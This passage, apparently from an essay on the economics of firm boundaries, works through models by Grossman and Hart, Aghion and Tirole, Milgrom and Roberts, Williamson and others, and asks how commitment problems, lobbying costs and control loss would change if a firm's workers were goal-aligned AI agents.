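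The owner can instead give her subordinate the formal right to decide. He then investigates more, and she has to live with some choices she dislikes. This assumes that the transfer is binding. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that it cannot be, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so delegation inside a firm is always informal.

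Aghion and Tirole describe several partial substitutes for a binding promise:

- **Overload.** A boss with many subordinates has little time to investigate any one project. In their model, the best number of subordinates is higher than it would be if their effort did not respond to her inattention. Promising to spend the time playing golf would not work, because she could always come back to the office.
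- **Expensive reversals.** If stopping a project that is under way costs more than a small mistake and less than a large one, the boss will intervene only over large mistakes.
- **Reputation.** A patient boss who deals with many subordinates over time may hold back in minor matters so that later subordinates trust her to do the same.

Making reversals expensive or relying on the boss's reputation brings a firm close to selective intervention, which counts against the view that it is impossible. But when reversals are expensive, the boss has to tolerate small mistakes or pay to reverse them, and she has reason to protect her reputation only if she expects to need it again.

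### Giving everyone the firm's payoff

In all four models the employee has a payoff of his own. Suppose instead that the employee is a goal-aligned AI. It chooses its effort e, and the owner later makes a decision d. Let U(e, d) be the firm's gain minus the cost of that effort, and suppose that both the AI and the owner want to maximize U.

The owner observes the worker's effort e and picks the d that maximizes U given that effort. The worker anticipates this and picks the e that leads to the highest U. Together, their choices give the highest U that any combination of e and d could produce. A binding promise about d could not improve on that, so the commitment problem disappears.

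The same holds when the payoffs change. In the table, V is the value of a good result to the firm, and B is the value of the firm's best project.

| Model | Effort with a private payoff | Effort with the firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and Hart, after the buyer takes over | Supplier's side invests 4, buyer 9 | Both invest 8 |
| Riordan | Ignores the promised reward | Works until more effort costs the firm more than it gains |
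| Crémer | e = (1 − m)W | e = V, whatever the owner learns |
| Aghion and Tirole | Investigates until the extra cost is (1 − E)b | Investigates until the extra cost is (1 − E)B |

In Grossman and Hart's example, the merged firm now earns 64, 4 more than the separate firms earned with self-interested managers. Grossman and Hart also consider a related case where the owner can fire the supplier's manager and collect the benefits of his work. The owner then stops overinvesting, because he counts both firms' gains as his own, but the manager has no reason to invest. A goal-aligned worker would still invest 8.

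Two separate firms would also earn 64 if both managers cared about the joint surplus, so ownership would no longer matter. Grossman and Hart reach the same conclusion for managers who can transfer all their benefits by contract, because that too removes the conflict of interest.

If the worker is a goal-aligned AI, the owner in Riordan's model keeps the better information without reducing the worker's effort, since the worker was not working for the reward. In Crémer's model, the owner can likewise learn as much as he likes about the worker. The AI could even report its own ability and be believed, though it might be mistaken.

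In Aghion and Tirole's model, the factor 1 − E remains when the worker is an AI that shares the firm's goal. The AI investigates less when the boss investigates more, as the human did, but this is now efficient. The human's effort was inefficient because he ignored the firm's gain from his discoveries. Suppose the best project is worth 1 and the two investigations cost e² and E². The boss and the worker each investigate until their own chance of success is 1/3. At least one of them finds the project with probability 5/9, and the investigations cost 2/9, leaving 1/3. If the worker raised its chance to 1/2, the net gain would fall to 11/36, because it would more often duplicate the boss's findings.

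Effort also still uses up resources. In the Grossman and Hart example, the best investments produce 128 and cost 64.

The argument holds only if the worker and the owner agree about more than their goal. A worker might share the owner's goal but expect her to misread the evidence. It would then estimate that her choice was worth only a fraction β of the best project, and it would regard being overruled as a loss to the firm. If it had the right to decide, it would investigate until the marginal cost was (1 − βE)B, which is more than (1 − E)B. Delegation could therefore still increase its effort, even though neither of them is selfish.

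A firm also cannot assume that its AI workers are goal-aligned. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares specifying an AI's rewards to writing an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot cover everything and so cannot be sure what the resulting system is pursuing. To the extent that the system pursues something other than the firm's goals, the private payoff returns, and so does the commitment problem.

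### Promises written in software

A loyal workforce does not make a firm's promises to outsiders more believable. In his guide for managers, Crémer asks why computer manufacturers don't make their own chips and sell the surplus to rivals, which would combine the advantages of integration and mass production. He answers that rivals hesitate to depend on a competitor, as Williamson had conceded. In a shortage, the manufacturer might supply itself first, and every order would reveal something about a rival's plans. Goal-aligned AI workers would make these fears more reasonable, since they would favour their own company whenever it gained by doing so.

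Software might supply the missing commitment. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that AI agents, unlike human negotiators, may be able to base their behaviour on one another's source code. It cites a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Tennenholtz showed that the players can cooperate even in a single round if each submits a program that can read the other's. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

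A chip maker could try something similar by publishing the program that allocates its chips. In a shortage, the program would give every customer, including the chip maker's own computer division, the same percentage of its order. Rivals could read the rule before designing their products around the chips.

They would still have to know that the chip maker was running the program they had read and would not replace it later. Otherwise Crémer's problem comes back, because an owner who can edit the code can still act after the contract is signed. To make the promise binding, he has to give control over changes to somebody else, such as an independent operator, and he loses part of the control that ownership was supposed to bring.

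Inspection also works much better for a simple rule than for a capable AI agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* stresses that the goals and behaviour of systems built by machine learning are opaque, even to their designers. A customer can check a ten-line allocation formula, but reading the billions of numbers inside a neural network would not tell him whether the agent will treat him fairly in a situation nobody anticipated.

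Grossman and Hart's objection applies to code as much as to contracts, because a program can bind the owner only in situations that its programmers managed to describe. The allocation rule covers the number of chips, but not which customer's technical problem the engineers look at first.

A binding rule also reduces flexibility. Suppose head office finds three good opportunities to intervene in a division each year, each worth 2, but staff work less because they fear other interventions, which loses the firm 4.5. With full discretion, the firm gains 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. A ban on all intervention removes both the fear and the gains, leaving the firm where it was before the merger. A trusted rule that permits intervention in two of the three cases yields 4. In general, the rule beats discretion when the gains it misses are smaller than the loss of effort it prevents.

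Whoever writes the rule has to recognise good opportunities in advance, though, and the most valuable ones may be those nobody foresaw. An exception for emergencies would help, but somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, and if that is the owner, the staff are back to relying on his promise. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts likewise point out that a centre with a policy of ignoring lobbyists will sometimes learn things it ought to act on.

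If a firm's workers were goal-aligned AIs that trusted head office's judgement, the 4.5 would be zero. A binding rule could then only make the firm miss out on gains, unless head office often misjudged its interventions.

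## Lobbying inside the firm

In the models so far, employees respond to what they expect the owner to do, but in a real firm they also try to change his decisions. A division head who wants a bigger budget argues for it at head office, and the heads who would lose money argue against it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts based an explanation of the limits of firms on this behaviour, most fully in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990). They call the losses influence costs. The term covers employees' efforts to sway a central decision for private benefit, the bad decisions that result, and the measures a firm takes to prevent both.

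### From haggling to lobbying

Milgrom and Roberts begin with the market. Suppose a supplier must spend 100 on a specialised plant that will bring in 130, but expects its customer to force the price down later and take 50 of that. The supplier would be left with 80, so it refuses to build. But if the customer pays 50 towards the plant at the start, the supplier spends 50 and receives 80, and the customer later gets its 50 back. The threat of a later price cut therefore affects who pays for the plant, but need not stop the supplier from building it.

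This works only if the two sides expect the same things and can negotiate each short-term deal at no cost. Grossman and Hart reached a different result because managers in their model cannot contract over investments at all. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that the main cost of using a market is bargaining, including the time it takes, the bluffing, and the good deals that fall through.

A merger replaces the bargaining with a boss who can settle the dispute. Milgrom and Roberts define a firm by this central authority more than by its ownership of machines. Their definition suits law firms, consultancies and software companies, which own little of value except the working relationships among their staff. A theory based on control of physical assets either doesn't apply to such firms or implies that they could grow without limit.

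Anyone with the power to make good interventions can also make bad ones, and an intervention that harms the firm may greatly benefit someone in it. Some people will therefore push for such interventions, while others work to prevent them. The firm can limit the centre's authority, but this also prevents some good interventions.

A conglomerate might buy a company and resolve to leave it alone, as Tenneco did with Houston Oil. Suppose the head of an older division then proposes that the new division buy its parts from him. He charges 10, his average cost, and an outside supplier charges 8. But an extra part costs him only 6 to make, so he tells head office that the firm would save 2 on each one. He may be right. The head of the new division now has to reply, and perhaps also defend her staff's salaries, which are higher than those elsewhere in the firm. She didn't have to do either when her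 company was independent. Milgrom and Roberts think that such arguments can take up much of executives' time.

Courts and regulators can also give orders to independent companies. But a judge has to justify an order by a rule, whereas an executive can replace a manager, change one person's pay or hand out a desirable job, so there is usually more to gain from lobbying the executive.

Separate firms also lobby each other. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, gives the example of customers who press a supplier for better delivery slots or the best batches. His model has two managers who depend on each other and disagree about two decisions. Each can slant the information that the other relies on. A manager's lobbying effort is the product of four things:

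- the number of decisions he does not control
- how much he cares about them
- how far the two managers disagree
- how much weight the decision-maker gives to information that he can slant

An effort of x costs x²/2, which rises faster than x because lobbying displaces trivial tasks first and then important ones. Suppose the last three factors all equal 1. If each manager controls one decision, each lobbies with an effort of 1, and the total cost is ½ + ½ = 1. If one manager controls both decisions, the other lobbies with an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, so uniting control doubles the cost of lobbying. Uniting control may still be worthwhile if the two decisions need to fit together.

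In this model, the decision-maker knows that the other manager slants the information, and corrects for the slant, so nobody is fooled. But a manager who stopped slanting it would do worse than he deserved, because the decision-maker would still make the correction.

IBM may be an example. Powell cites research on the company's 1984 decision to take power away from its personal computer division in Boca Raton, Florida. Afterwards the division's head regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, dealing with internal politics and getting plans approved.

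### Three kinds of loss

Milgrom and Roberts divide influence costs into three categories. The first is the distortion of people's work. Employees spend time finding out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them. They withhold information from head office and one another. A manager who worries about how a failure would look may turn down a risky project the firm should attempt.

The centre may then make worse decisions. If it knows what each person wants, it can sometimes correct for the slant, as the decision-maker does in Powell's model, but often it can't. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending. A request for money may reflect rivalry between the services, an officer's career ambitions or a real danger to the country. Congress cannot tell how much each contributed, and knowing that would still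 not give it the officers' information.

The remaining category is the losses a firm accepts to prevent lobbying. A firm may promote people by seniority, which leaves nothing to argue about but sometimes puts the wrong person in the job. It may restrict who can talk to senior managers, who then miss information they need. Some universities require each school to cover its spending from its own revenue. The schools have less reason to complain about one another's salaries, because the central administration cannot easily move money between them, but the university also gives up useful transfers.

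Milgrom and Roberts interpret the employment practices of Japanese firms as limiting lobbying. Key employees had jobs for life, people of the same age earned similar pay, and promotion depended largely on seniority. Few decisions could greatly help or harm an employee personally, so the firm could involve its staff in decisions without inviting excessive lobbying.

A laboratory experiment by Corgnet, Martin and Ndodjang supports the idea that lobbying makes such rules more attractive. When participants could try to influence managers' decisions about rewards, many did, and performance fell considerably because managers offered weaker incentives. Schemes that paid everyone equally did better when participants could lobby than when they could not.

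### Why the centre keeps listening

The people affected by a decision are often the people who know most about it, so head office cannot stop listening to them without losing information it needs. This limits the simplest remedy for lobbying, which is to ignore or punish lobbyists. Milgrom and Roberts assume that firms do this wherever they can.

A promise to ignore what employees say is also hard to keep. Suppose a firm promises to promote whichever of two employees produces more this year. Anna produces 10 and Ben produces 8, but Ben has spent part of the year on a course, and the firm now expects him to be worth 5 more than Anna in the new job. The firm keeps Anna's output even if it breaks the promise, so it does better by promoting Ben. Next year's candidates will see this and spend time on courses too.

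This is the commitment problem again, which is why Crémer groups influence costs with the other solutions to the merger puzzle.

Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, had already analysed how a firm should respond. In their model, employees divide their time between productive work and building up credentials for a better job. They need not be dishonest, but they have information the firm needs for its decision and a personal stake in the outcome.

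Suppose a promotion is worth 100 to an employee. The firm judges candidates partly on credentials, with weight w, and partly on output, with weight 1 − w. Each day he spends on credentials raises his chance of promotion by 5w percentage points, and each day of work raises it by 5(1 − w) points. If credentials are a good guide to who will do the new job well, the firm might set w at 0.8. A day on credentials is then worth 4 to him and a day of work is worth 1, so he neglects his work.

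The firm has three ways to change this, corresponding to those in the 1988 paper:

- **Limit participation.** The firm can refuse to look at anything the candidates submit. Credentials then earn him nothing, and the firm learns less about him.
- **Change the criteria.** If w falls below 0.5, work becomes the better way to win promotion. The firm will sometimes choose a good worker who is unsuited to the new job.
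- **Pay for output.** A bonus of more than 3 for each day of work also makes work the better choice.

Milgrom and Roberts show that an efficient organisation uses the bonus only as a last resort, after changing participation and criteria. A likely reason is that a slight change in the criteria does little harm, since it alters the decision only when two candidates are nearly equal. The result helps to explain why firms put up with promotion rules that look wasteful. But the firm has to stick to the new criteria once it has seen the candidates, and Anna's case shows why it may not. A rigid rule such as seniority is easier to keep, because everyone can see when the firm breaks it.

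### Units with poor prospects

Lobbying should be most intense where people have most to lose. *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) applies this to firms with several units. If one unit is in decline, head office has to decide how far to shrink it, and the people who might lose their jobs have a strong reason to argue against cuts. The prospect of layoffs therefore adds to the firm's influence costs.

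In their model, the arguments do not succeed. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) point out in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that investment in this model stays efficient, and the only loss is the time and effort managers spend trying to save their divisions.

Selling the unit ends this lobbying, because its managers can no longer appeal to a head office that controls other divisions' money. Meyer and colleagues use this to explain why firms tend to sell units that perform badly, and why the buyers are often companies in a related business. A focused company has fewer of the additional influence costs that such lobbying creates, or none. On this account, a large firm may sell a division whose operations it could run perfectly well.

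Scharfstein and Stein also expect managers of weak divisions to cause more trouble, but their reason is that these managers give up less when they stop working. Suppose a day's work adds 10 to the output of a strong division and 4 to that of a weak one, and each manager enjoys a tenth of his division's output, in perks or pride. The first manager loses 1 by taking a day away from work, and the second loses 0.4. If a day spent polishing his résumé improves a manager's bargaining position by 0.6, only the manager of the weak division will do it.

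The chief executive then has to offer that manager more to keep him. Shareholders would prefer her to pay him in cash, but they cannot make her. Because she runs the firm for them rather than for herself, she gives up less personally by giving his division a larger share of the investment budget. Scharfstein and Stein call the outcome a kind of "socialism", in which strong divisions subsidise weak ones. It requires both the manager and the chief executive to be self-interested. If only the manager were, she would pay him a larger salary, and the firm's investment could still go to the right places.

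Another model appears to give the opposite result. *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) finds that lobbying makes change more costly when a firm's prospects are good, which would explain why many firms reform only in a crisis that threatens their survival. The two results are compatible if lobbying depends on how a unit is doing relative to the rest of the firm. A declining division has most reason to lobby when the rest of the firm is rich enough to rescue it, and less reason when the whole firm is close to bankruptcy, because there is less to win.

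### A contest for one budget

A standard model of contests gives an idea of how much lobbying can waste. Two division heads compete for a budget worth R to whichever one gets it. They spend x and y on lobbying, measured in the same units as R, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of total spending. Their projects are equally good, so the firm gains nothing from the contest.

The first head chooses x to maximise

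R × x/(x + y) − x.

He stops when one more unit of spending raises his expected prize by one unit, which happens when R × y/(x + y)² = 1. The other head faces the same problem, so in equilibrium x = y. Substituting gives R/(4x) = 1, so x = R/4.

If R is 100, each head spends 25. Together they spend half the prize, and each still has a one in two chance of winning, the same as if neither had spent anything. They cannot easily agree to stop, because if one spends nothing, the other can win for certain by spending even a little.

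More competitors make the waste worse. When n division heads compete for the same budget, each spends R(n − 1)/n², and together they spend R(n − 1)/n. Two heads waste half of the prize, and ten waste nine-tenths. This is one reason influence costs might rise as a firm adds divisions, provided that head office makes them all compete for the same money. A firm that gave each division a fixed budget would avoid the contest but could not move funds to the best project.

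R is what the budget is worth to each head personally, which may be far less than it is worth to the firm. If each head values the prestige of winning a budget of 100 million at 40,000, the two together waste 20,000, not 50 million. In the model, all lobbying is also waste, but in practice some of it gives head office useful information.

### Division heads with no private stake

Suppose the two heads are goal-aligned AI workers. Each wants the firm to do well, the projects are equally good, and neither cares which division gets the money. Winning is worth nothing to either of them, so they spend nothing on lobbying. Powell's model implies the same. He assumes that managers disagree because they get private benefits from different decisions. If these benefits disappear and nothing else divides the managers, they have no disagreement and don't lobby.

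The credentials problem also changes, because a goal-aligned worker takes a course only if the firm gains more from what the worker learns than it loses in output. The worker can tell head office that a colleague would do the new job better. Head office no longer needs to promise to ignore such information, because nobody will misuse its willingness to listen.

The firm would therefore save the time people now spend on lobbying, and it could also drop the rules that keep lobbying out. It could promote on merit, let anyone talk to head office, and move money between divisions without provoking a fight. A declining unit could report that it should close, and the firm would have one less reason to sell it.

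Advocacy can survive, however, if the heads have different evidence. Suppose each believes its own project is worth 120 to the firm and the other's is worth 100, because each has talked to its own customers. Each then thinks the firm will gain 20 if its own project wins. If effort affects the decision as before, the contest is the same with R equal to 20, and each head spends 5.

| Division heads | Value each sees in winning | Each spends | Total spent |
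|---|---|---|---|
| Want the budget for themselves | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Want the best result for their own division, which would earn 100 from the budget | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Want the best result for the firm, and each thinks its own project is better by 20 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Want the best result for the firm, and agree about the projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honest advocacy of this kind requires the heads to keep disagreeing, either because they cannot easily exchange what they know or because they interpret the same evidence differently. It also requires head office to respond to effort, such as the length or polish of a proposal, rather than to the evidence alone. Two AI workers that started from the same assumptions and could show each other everything they knew would reach the same estimate and stop arguing, although exchanging and reading the evidence would still use resources.

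The second row of the table describes a mistake a firm could make even with obedient AIs. If it tells each AI to maximise its own division's profit, the AIs will be obedient but not goal-aligned, and they will compete for the budget as fiercely as ambitious humans would. Firms still have reasons to give such instructions. A division's profit is easier to measure than its contribution to the whole firm, and a firm may want each side to make the best possible case, as opposing lawyers do in court. A firm that chooses advocacy for this second reason should weigh what it learns against the resources the advocacy uses.

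People outside the workforce would still have private stakes in the firm's decisions. Residents of a town that might lose its factory will lobby whoever makes the decision, human or AI. Milgrom and Roberts stress that their argument applies to any central authority. An older theory of rent-seeking, which the economist Gordon Tullock began in 1967, holds that government favours are wasteful because companies use up resources trying to win them. Milgrom and Roberts think its supporters were wrong to treat this as a problem of government alone. They do find plenty of lobbying in government, and quote the former US Secretary of State George Shultz on Washington, "Nothing ever gets settled in this town." They suggest that constitutional limits on government help an economy partly by reducing what anyone can gain from influencing it. An AI-run authority that controlled things people cared about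 would have the same reason to accept limits, however loyal its staff were.

### Mistakes at the centre

Milgrom and Roberts distinguish influence costs from another cost of central authority, which is that the people in charge may intervene when they shouldn't, even if nobody lobbies. Some have a personal interest in the decision, such as a protégé to promote, and some take bribes. A bribe itself only transfers money, so the loss to the firm comes from the worse decision it buys. Others have the propensity to manage that Williamson described, and feel that the firm pays them to intervene.

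Better people at the top can reduce the losses from lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts think that honest, wise decision-makers who care about the organisation's results might even eliminate them. Honesty alone would not be enough, since the head office in the earlier example meant well but was right only four times in ten.

The damage also depends on how often intervention would help. Suppose head office could overrule a division on 100 occasions in a year. Intervening would gain 3 on each of 10 occasions and lose 3 on each of the other 90. Head office judges each occasion correctly four times out of five, so it intervenes on 8 of the good occasions and 18 of the bad ones. The firm ends the year 30 worse off than if head office had never intervened. To break even, head office would have to be right nine times out of ten.

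A centre that knew these figures would leave the divisions alone. It does harm when it overestimates its own judgement or doesn't realise how seldom a division needs correcting. Goal-aligned subordinates do not remove either error, but they could help the centre discover it. A human manager may hesitate to tell the chief executive that her last ten interventions lost money. A goal-aligned AI would have no career to protect and could report the losses as soon as it noticed them. It might misjudge them too, though, particularly if it had learned from the same data as the centre.

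## Costs that remain when everyone wants the same thing

Economists have described several other costs of size that would remain in a firm with loyal staff, using models in which nobody lobbies, shirks or cheats. But AI workers may have advantages over people besides loyalty. A firm could copy a trained worker, let all its workers use one shared memory, and buy more computation for difficult decisions. Each would reduce some of these costs, though copying could make one of them worse.

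### Two divisions with different customers

Team theory isolates the cost of scattered information by assuming that everyone in a group has the same interests and beliefs. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner (1972) studied how such a group should gather information and divide it among its members.

For example, suppose a firm sells a machine through two regional divisions, and each division chooses the size of its own version. Let θ1 and θ2 be the sizes that customers in the two regions would like best, measured as departures from a standard size. They are independent of each other, average zero and have a variance of 1. The divisions choose sizes a1 and a2. The firm loses money when a version doesn't suit its region, and also when the two versions differ, because they then need different parts:

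Loss = (a1 − θ1)² + (a2 − θ2)² + (a1 − a2)²

Suppose each division knows only what its own customers want. Division 1 expects a2 to be zero on average, so it chooses a1 = θ1/2, halfway between θ1 and zero. Division 2 likewise chooses a2 = θ2/2. The first two terms then average 1/4 each and the third averages 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1.00.

If both divisions know both numbers, the best choices are a1 = (2θ1 + θ2)/3 and a2 = (θ1 + 2θ2)/3. Each of the three terms is then (θ1 − θ2)²/9, which averages 2/9, so the expected loss is 0.67. The difference of 0.33 is due to separate information alone. The remaining 0.67 is there because the two regions need different machines.

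The table adds two more cases. In the first row, the divisions are separate firms, each of which cares about its own customers and bears half the cost of any difference between the versions. In the third row, division 2 learns what division 1 knows, but division 1 doesn't learn what division 2 knows.

| Arrangement | Division 1 chooses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, no communication | 2θ1/3 | 1.11 |
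| One goal, no communication | θ1/2 | 1.00 |
| One goal, division 2 also knows θ1 | 2θ1/3 | 0.83 |
| One goal, both know everything | (2θ1 + θ2)/3 | 0.67 |

Sharing a goal saves 0.11 here, and sharing information saves another 0.33. The proportions would differ with other numbers, but the first row shows that the two divisions do better as one firm even if they never share information, so separate information cannot by itself explain why firms stay apart.

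The example is easy to solve because the best rules are simple multiples of what each division sees. *Information Structure Design in Team Decision Problems* (2017) credits Radner (1962) with the general method, which finds such rules by solving linear equations. The mathematics gets much harder when one member's action affects what another member knows. If division 1's machine is visible to division 2, division 2 can work out θ1 from its size, so division 1's choice is also a message. According to *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (2012), Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that the best decisions in such problems can be complex.

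More computation would help with problems like Witsenhausen's, but it would not reduce the 0.33. Division 1 can't learn anything about θ2 by thinking longer about θ1, because the two are independent. Using copies of the same AI in both divisions wouldn't help either. The copies would know each other's decision rule perfectly, but the human divisions in the example already do, and neither copy would know what the other's customers had just asked for.

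Shared memory is the appropriate remedy. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) shows mathematically that a team with shared observations can be treated as a single central decision-maker. How much sharing helps depends on how fresh the records are. If each division can read the other's records from yesterday, and those records have a correlation of 0.8 with today's conditions, the expected loss falls to 1 − 0.8²/3, or about 0.79, which closes nearly two-thirds of the gap.

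Reading also takes time. If every division talks to every other, ten divisions have 45 communication paths and a hundred have 4,950. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory of firm growth to teams of AI agents and includes this increase in paths among the costs of growth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central hub needs only one link to each unit. A shared memory could serve as that hub, but each worker would still have to search everything the others had written for the few records relevant to its decision.

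### Instructions that pass through many hands

Coase suspected that an entrepreneur makes more mistakes as his firm grows. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) proposed an explanation based on control loss, a theory he later criticised. One manager can supervise only a limited number of people, so a growing firm has to add layers of management. If each layer carries out only a fraction α of what the layer above intends, the losses compound with each added layer.

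Let s be the number of people each manager supervises and h the number of handovers between the top and the production workers. The firm has s^h production workers, and their useful output is (αs)^h. The table uses s = 5 and α = 0.9. In the last column, everyone earns 1 and each unit of useful output is worth 2. This simplifies Williamson's model, in which managers earn more than the people they supervise.

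| Handovers | Production workers | All staff | Share of intentions that survives | Useful output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 90% | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 | 81% | 20 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 | 73% | 91 | 26 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 | 66% | 410 | 39 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 | 59% | 1,845 | −215 |

Each extra layer multiplies the staff by about 5 but useful output by only 4.5. The firm gains by growing for a while, because it makes a profit on most of the people it adds. But at the fifth handover, total pay exceeds the value of what the staff produce.

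Some causes of a low α, such as shirking and lobbying, arise from people's motives. In a paper that contrasts real organisations with team theory, Groves expects employees far down a large hierarchy to pursue goals quite different from the organisation's, especially when its leaders cannot monitor them.

Messages can also become distorted without any bad motive. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few steps, and opinions turned into their opposites, although people were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl became a drawing of a cat.

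The person at the top also has limited time. If she was fully occupied before the firm expanded, she can follow the new units only by learning less about the old ones, so she gives everyone less detailed instructions. Williamson wrote that control loss would occur even if subordinates' objectives perfectly matched their superiors'.

Nobody has measured how much of α comes from each cause. Suppose half of the 10% loss at each handover is due to private aims and the rest to honest misunderstanding. Goal-aligned AI workers would then raise α to 0.95. With the other numbers unchanged, the most profitable firm would have eight handovers instead of four, and 390,625 production workers instead of 625. Because the result is so sensitive to α, it is not much use for predicting the size of any actual firm, but it does show that a modest loss from honest misunderstanding is compatible with a very large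 organisation.

Some evidence suggests that α depends on what managers pass down. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control through output, in which a manager judges results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control through behaviour, in which a manager supervises how people work, showed almost no consistency between levels. The paper argues that supervision of behaviour depends on local conditions and can therefore be expected to vary within a firm. If so, a different practice lower down may be a sensible adjustment rather than control loss.

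*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) is more pessimistic. It simulates a boss and a subordinate who never cheats or shirks. Each message between them gets slightly garbled, and the boss uses the answers she receives to decide what to ask next. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, her control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. In the other two, it also collapsed when the simulation ran longer.

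This result depends heavily on the assumption that poor questions produce disproportionately poor answers. When the researchers first made answer quality proportional to question quality, control fluctuated but did not collapse. It collapsed after they added the assumption, which they justify with experiments showing that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. Even then, an occasional inspection that bypassed the subordinate could break the spiral.

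An older model by Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller allowed monitoring to correct errors, and implied that firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. But a receiver who has several copies of a garbled message can correct errors by comparing them. If three independent copies are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. With this comparison at each of five handovers, 87% of the message survives, compared with 59% without it.

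More computation would allow those extra readings. It might also let one manager supervise more workers. If each AI manager could direct 56 subordinates instead of 5, instructions would reach 3,125 production workers in two handovers, and 81% of the instructions would survive. Shared memory reduces garbling even more, because every worker can read the original instruction, but it does not help a top manager who has no time to write detailed instructions for everyone.

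A manager copied from the top decision-maker would probably interpret her instructions much as she intended. But a majority vote corrects misreadings only if the readers make different mistakes, and three copies of one AI may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Even if communication between copies becomes nearly perfect, as some forecasters expect, they may still pass on a wrong instruction.

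Williamson's later criticism also applies, since a firm doesn't have to direct everything from the top. Five separate firms with four handovers each would earn about 195 between them, but if one boss directed them all through a fifth layer, they would lose 215. An owner who bought all five and left them alone would keep the 195. Control loss therefore limits how much one authority can usefully direct, and it may own much more than that.

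### One vocabulary for different kinds of work

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. Investigators found no individual guilty. One cause was that the Air Force took the word "aircraft" to include helicopters and the Army pilots did not, so the two groups of pilots had different ideas of who was allowed in the area.

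Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, present a theory of specialised codes, the technical vocabularies that groups develop for their own work. Their model leaves out incentives altogether. In their example, a salesman describes a customer's problem to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of words, so some words must cover several kinds of problem. The broader the word, the longer the engineer needs to find out what is wrong. An efficient code therefore has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

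Two departments with different common problems therefore need different codes. Suppose there are four types of problem and each worker can learn two words. In department A, 70% of customers have a problem of type 1 and 10% have each of the others. In department B, 70% have type 4 and 10% have each of the others. Department A does best with one word for type 1 and another for everything else. Its engineer then has to consider 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 types per customer on average. Department B does equally well with one word for type 4 and another for everything else. If the departments share one code, the lowest average they can achieve is 2 types per customer.

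Two departments might share a code so that an idle engineer in one can help the other's customers. In one of the paper's examples, each department's engineer can serve one customer a day. Each salesman has a one in four chance of meeting no customers and a one in four chance of meeting two; otherwise he meets one. The two departments together serve an average of 1.5 customers a day if they work separately and 1.625 if they can pass customers to each other.

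Suppose a served customer is worth 10 before the cost of diagnosis. Whether to share a code then depends on how expensive it is for an engineer to consider each type of problem:

| Cost per type considered | Profit with separate codes | Profit with a common code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 × (10 − 3.2) = 10.2 | 1.625 × (10 − 4) = 9.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 × (10 − 1.6) = 12.6 | 1.625 × (10 − 2) = 13 |

In the first row, the vaguer language costs more than the extra customers bring in. Crémer and colleagues conclude that firms "cannot capture the synergy and leave everything else the same". This weakens the merger argument, which adds the gains from coordination to what the units already earn. But a merged firm could let the departments keep their own codes and earn 10.2 as before. Like scattered information, incompatible codes reduce the gain from merging.

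A firm can also let its departments keep their own words and employ a manager to translate when a customer moves between them. In the first row of the table, the manager would have to cost less than 0.85 a day to be worth employing, because even perfect translation could not raise profit above 1.625 × 6.8 = 11.05.

In the model, the engineer never does better by learning a few special words for each department, because every word that only one salesman uses takes up a place in the engineer's memory that a shared word could have filled. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong for real firms, where some people can learn more words than others. But it explains why a partly shared language can be a poor compromise.

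More computation directly reduces this cost. If every worker could learn four words, each type would have its own word, and the departments could communicate precisely without giving anything up. Lower diagnosis costs also help, as the second row of the table shows. Crémer and colleagues expected information technology to make firms broader and to remove layers of managers who mainly translate. Their example of the Broad Institute, a genomics laboratory, is consistent with this. Its scientists and engineers could not understand one another until the institute adopted a common vocabulary based on statistical process control. Afterwards it could organise large projects around mixed teams, and managers spent less time on coordination.

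Copies of one AI would begin with a common language, but it might not suit either department well. If the firm then trained each copy on its own department's problems, their vocabularies could drift apart, as human ones do. A shared dictionary would let a worker look up an unfamiliar term from another department, but it would have helped less over Iraq, because a pilot who thinks he knows what "aircraft" means has no reason to look it up.

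### Goods that have no outside price

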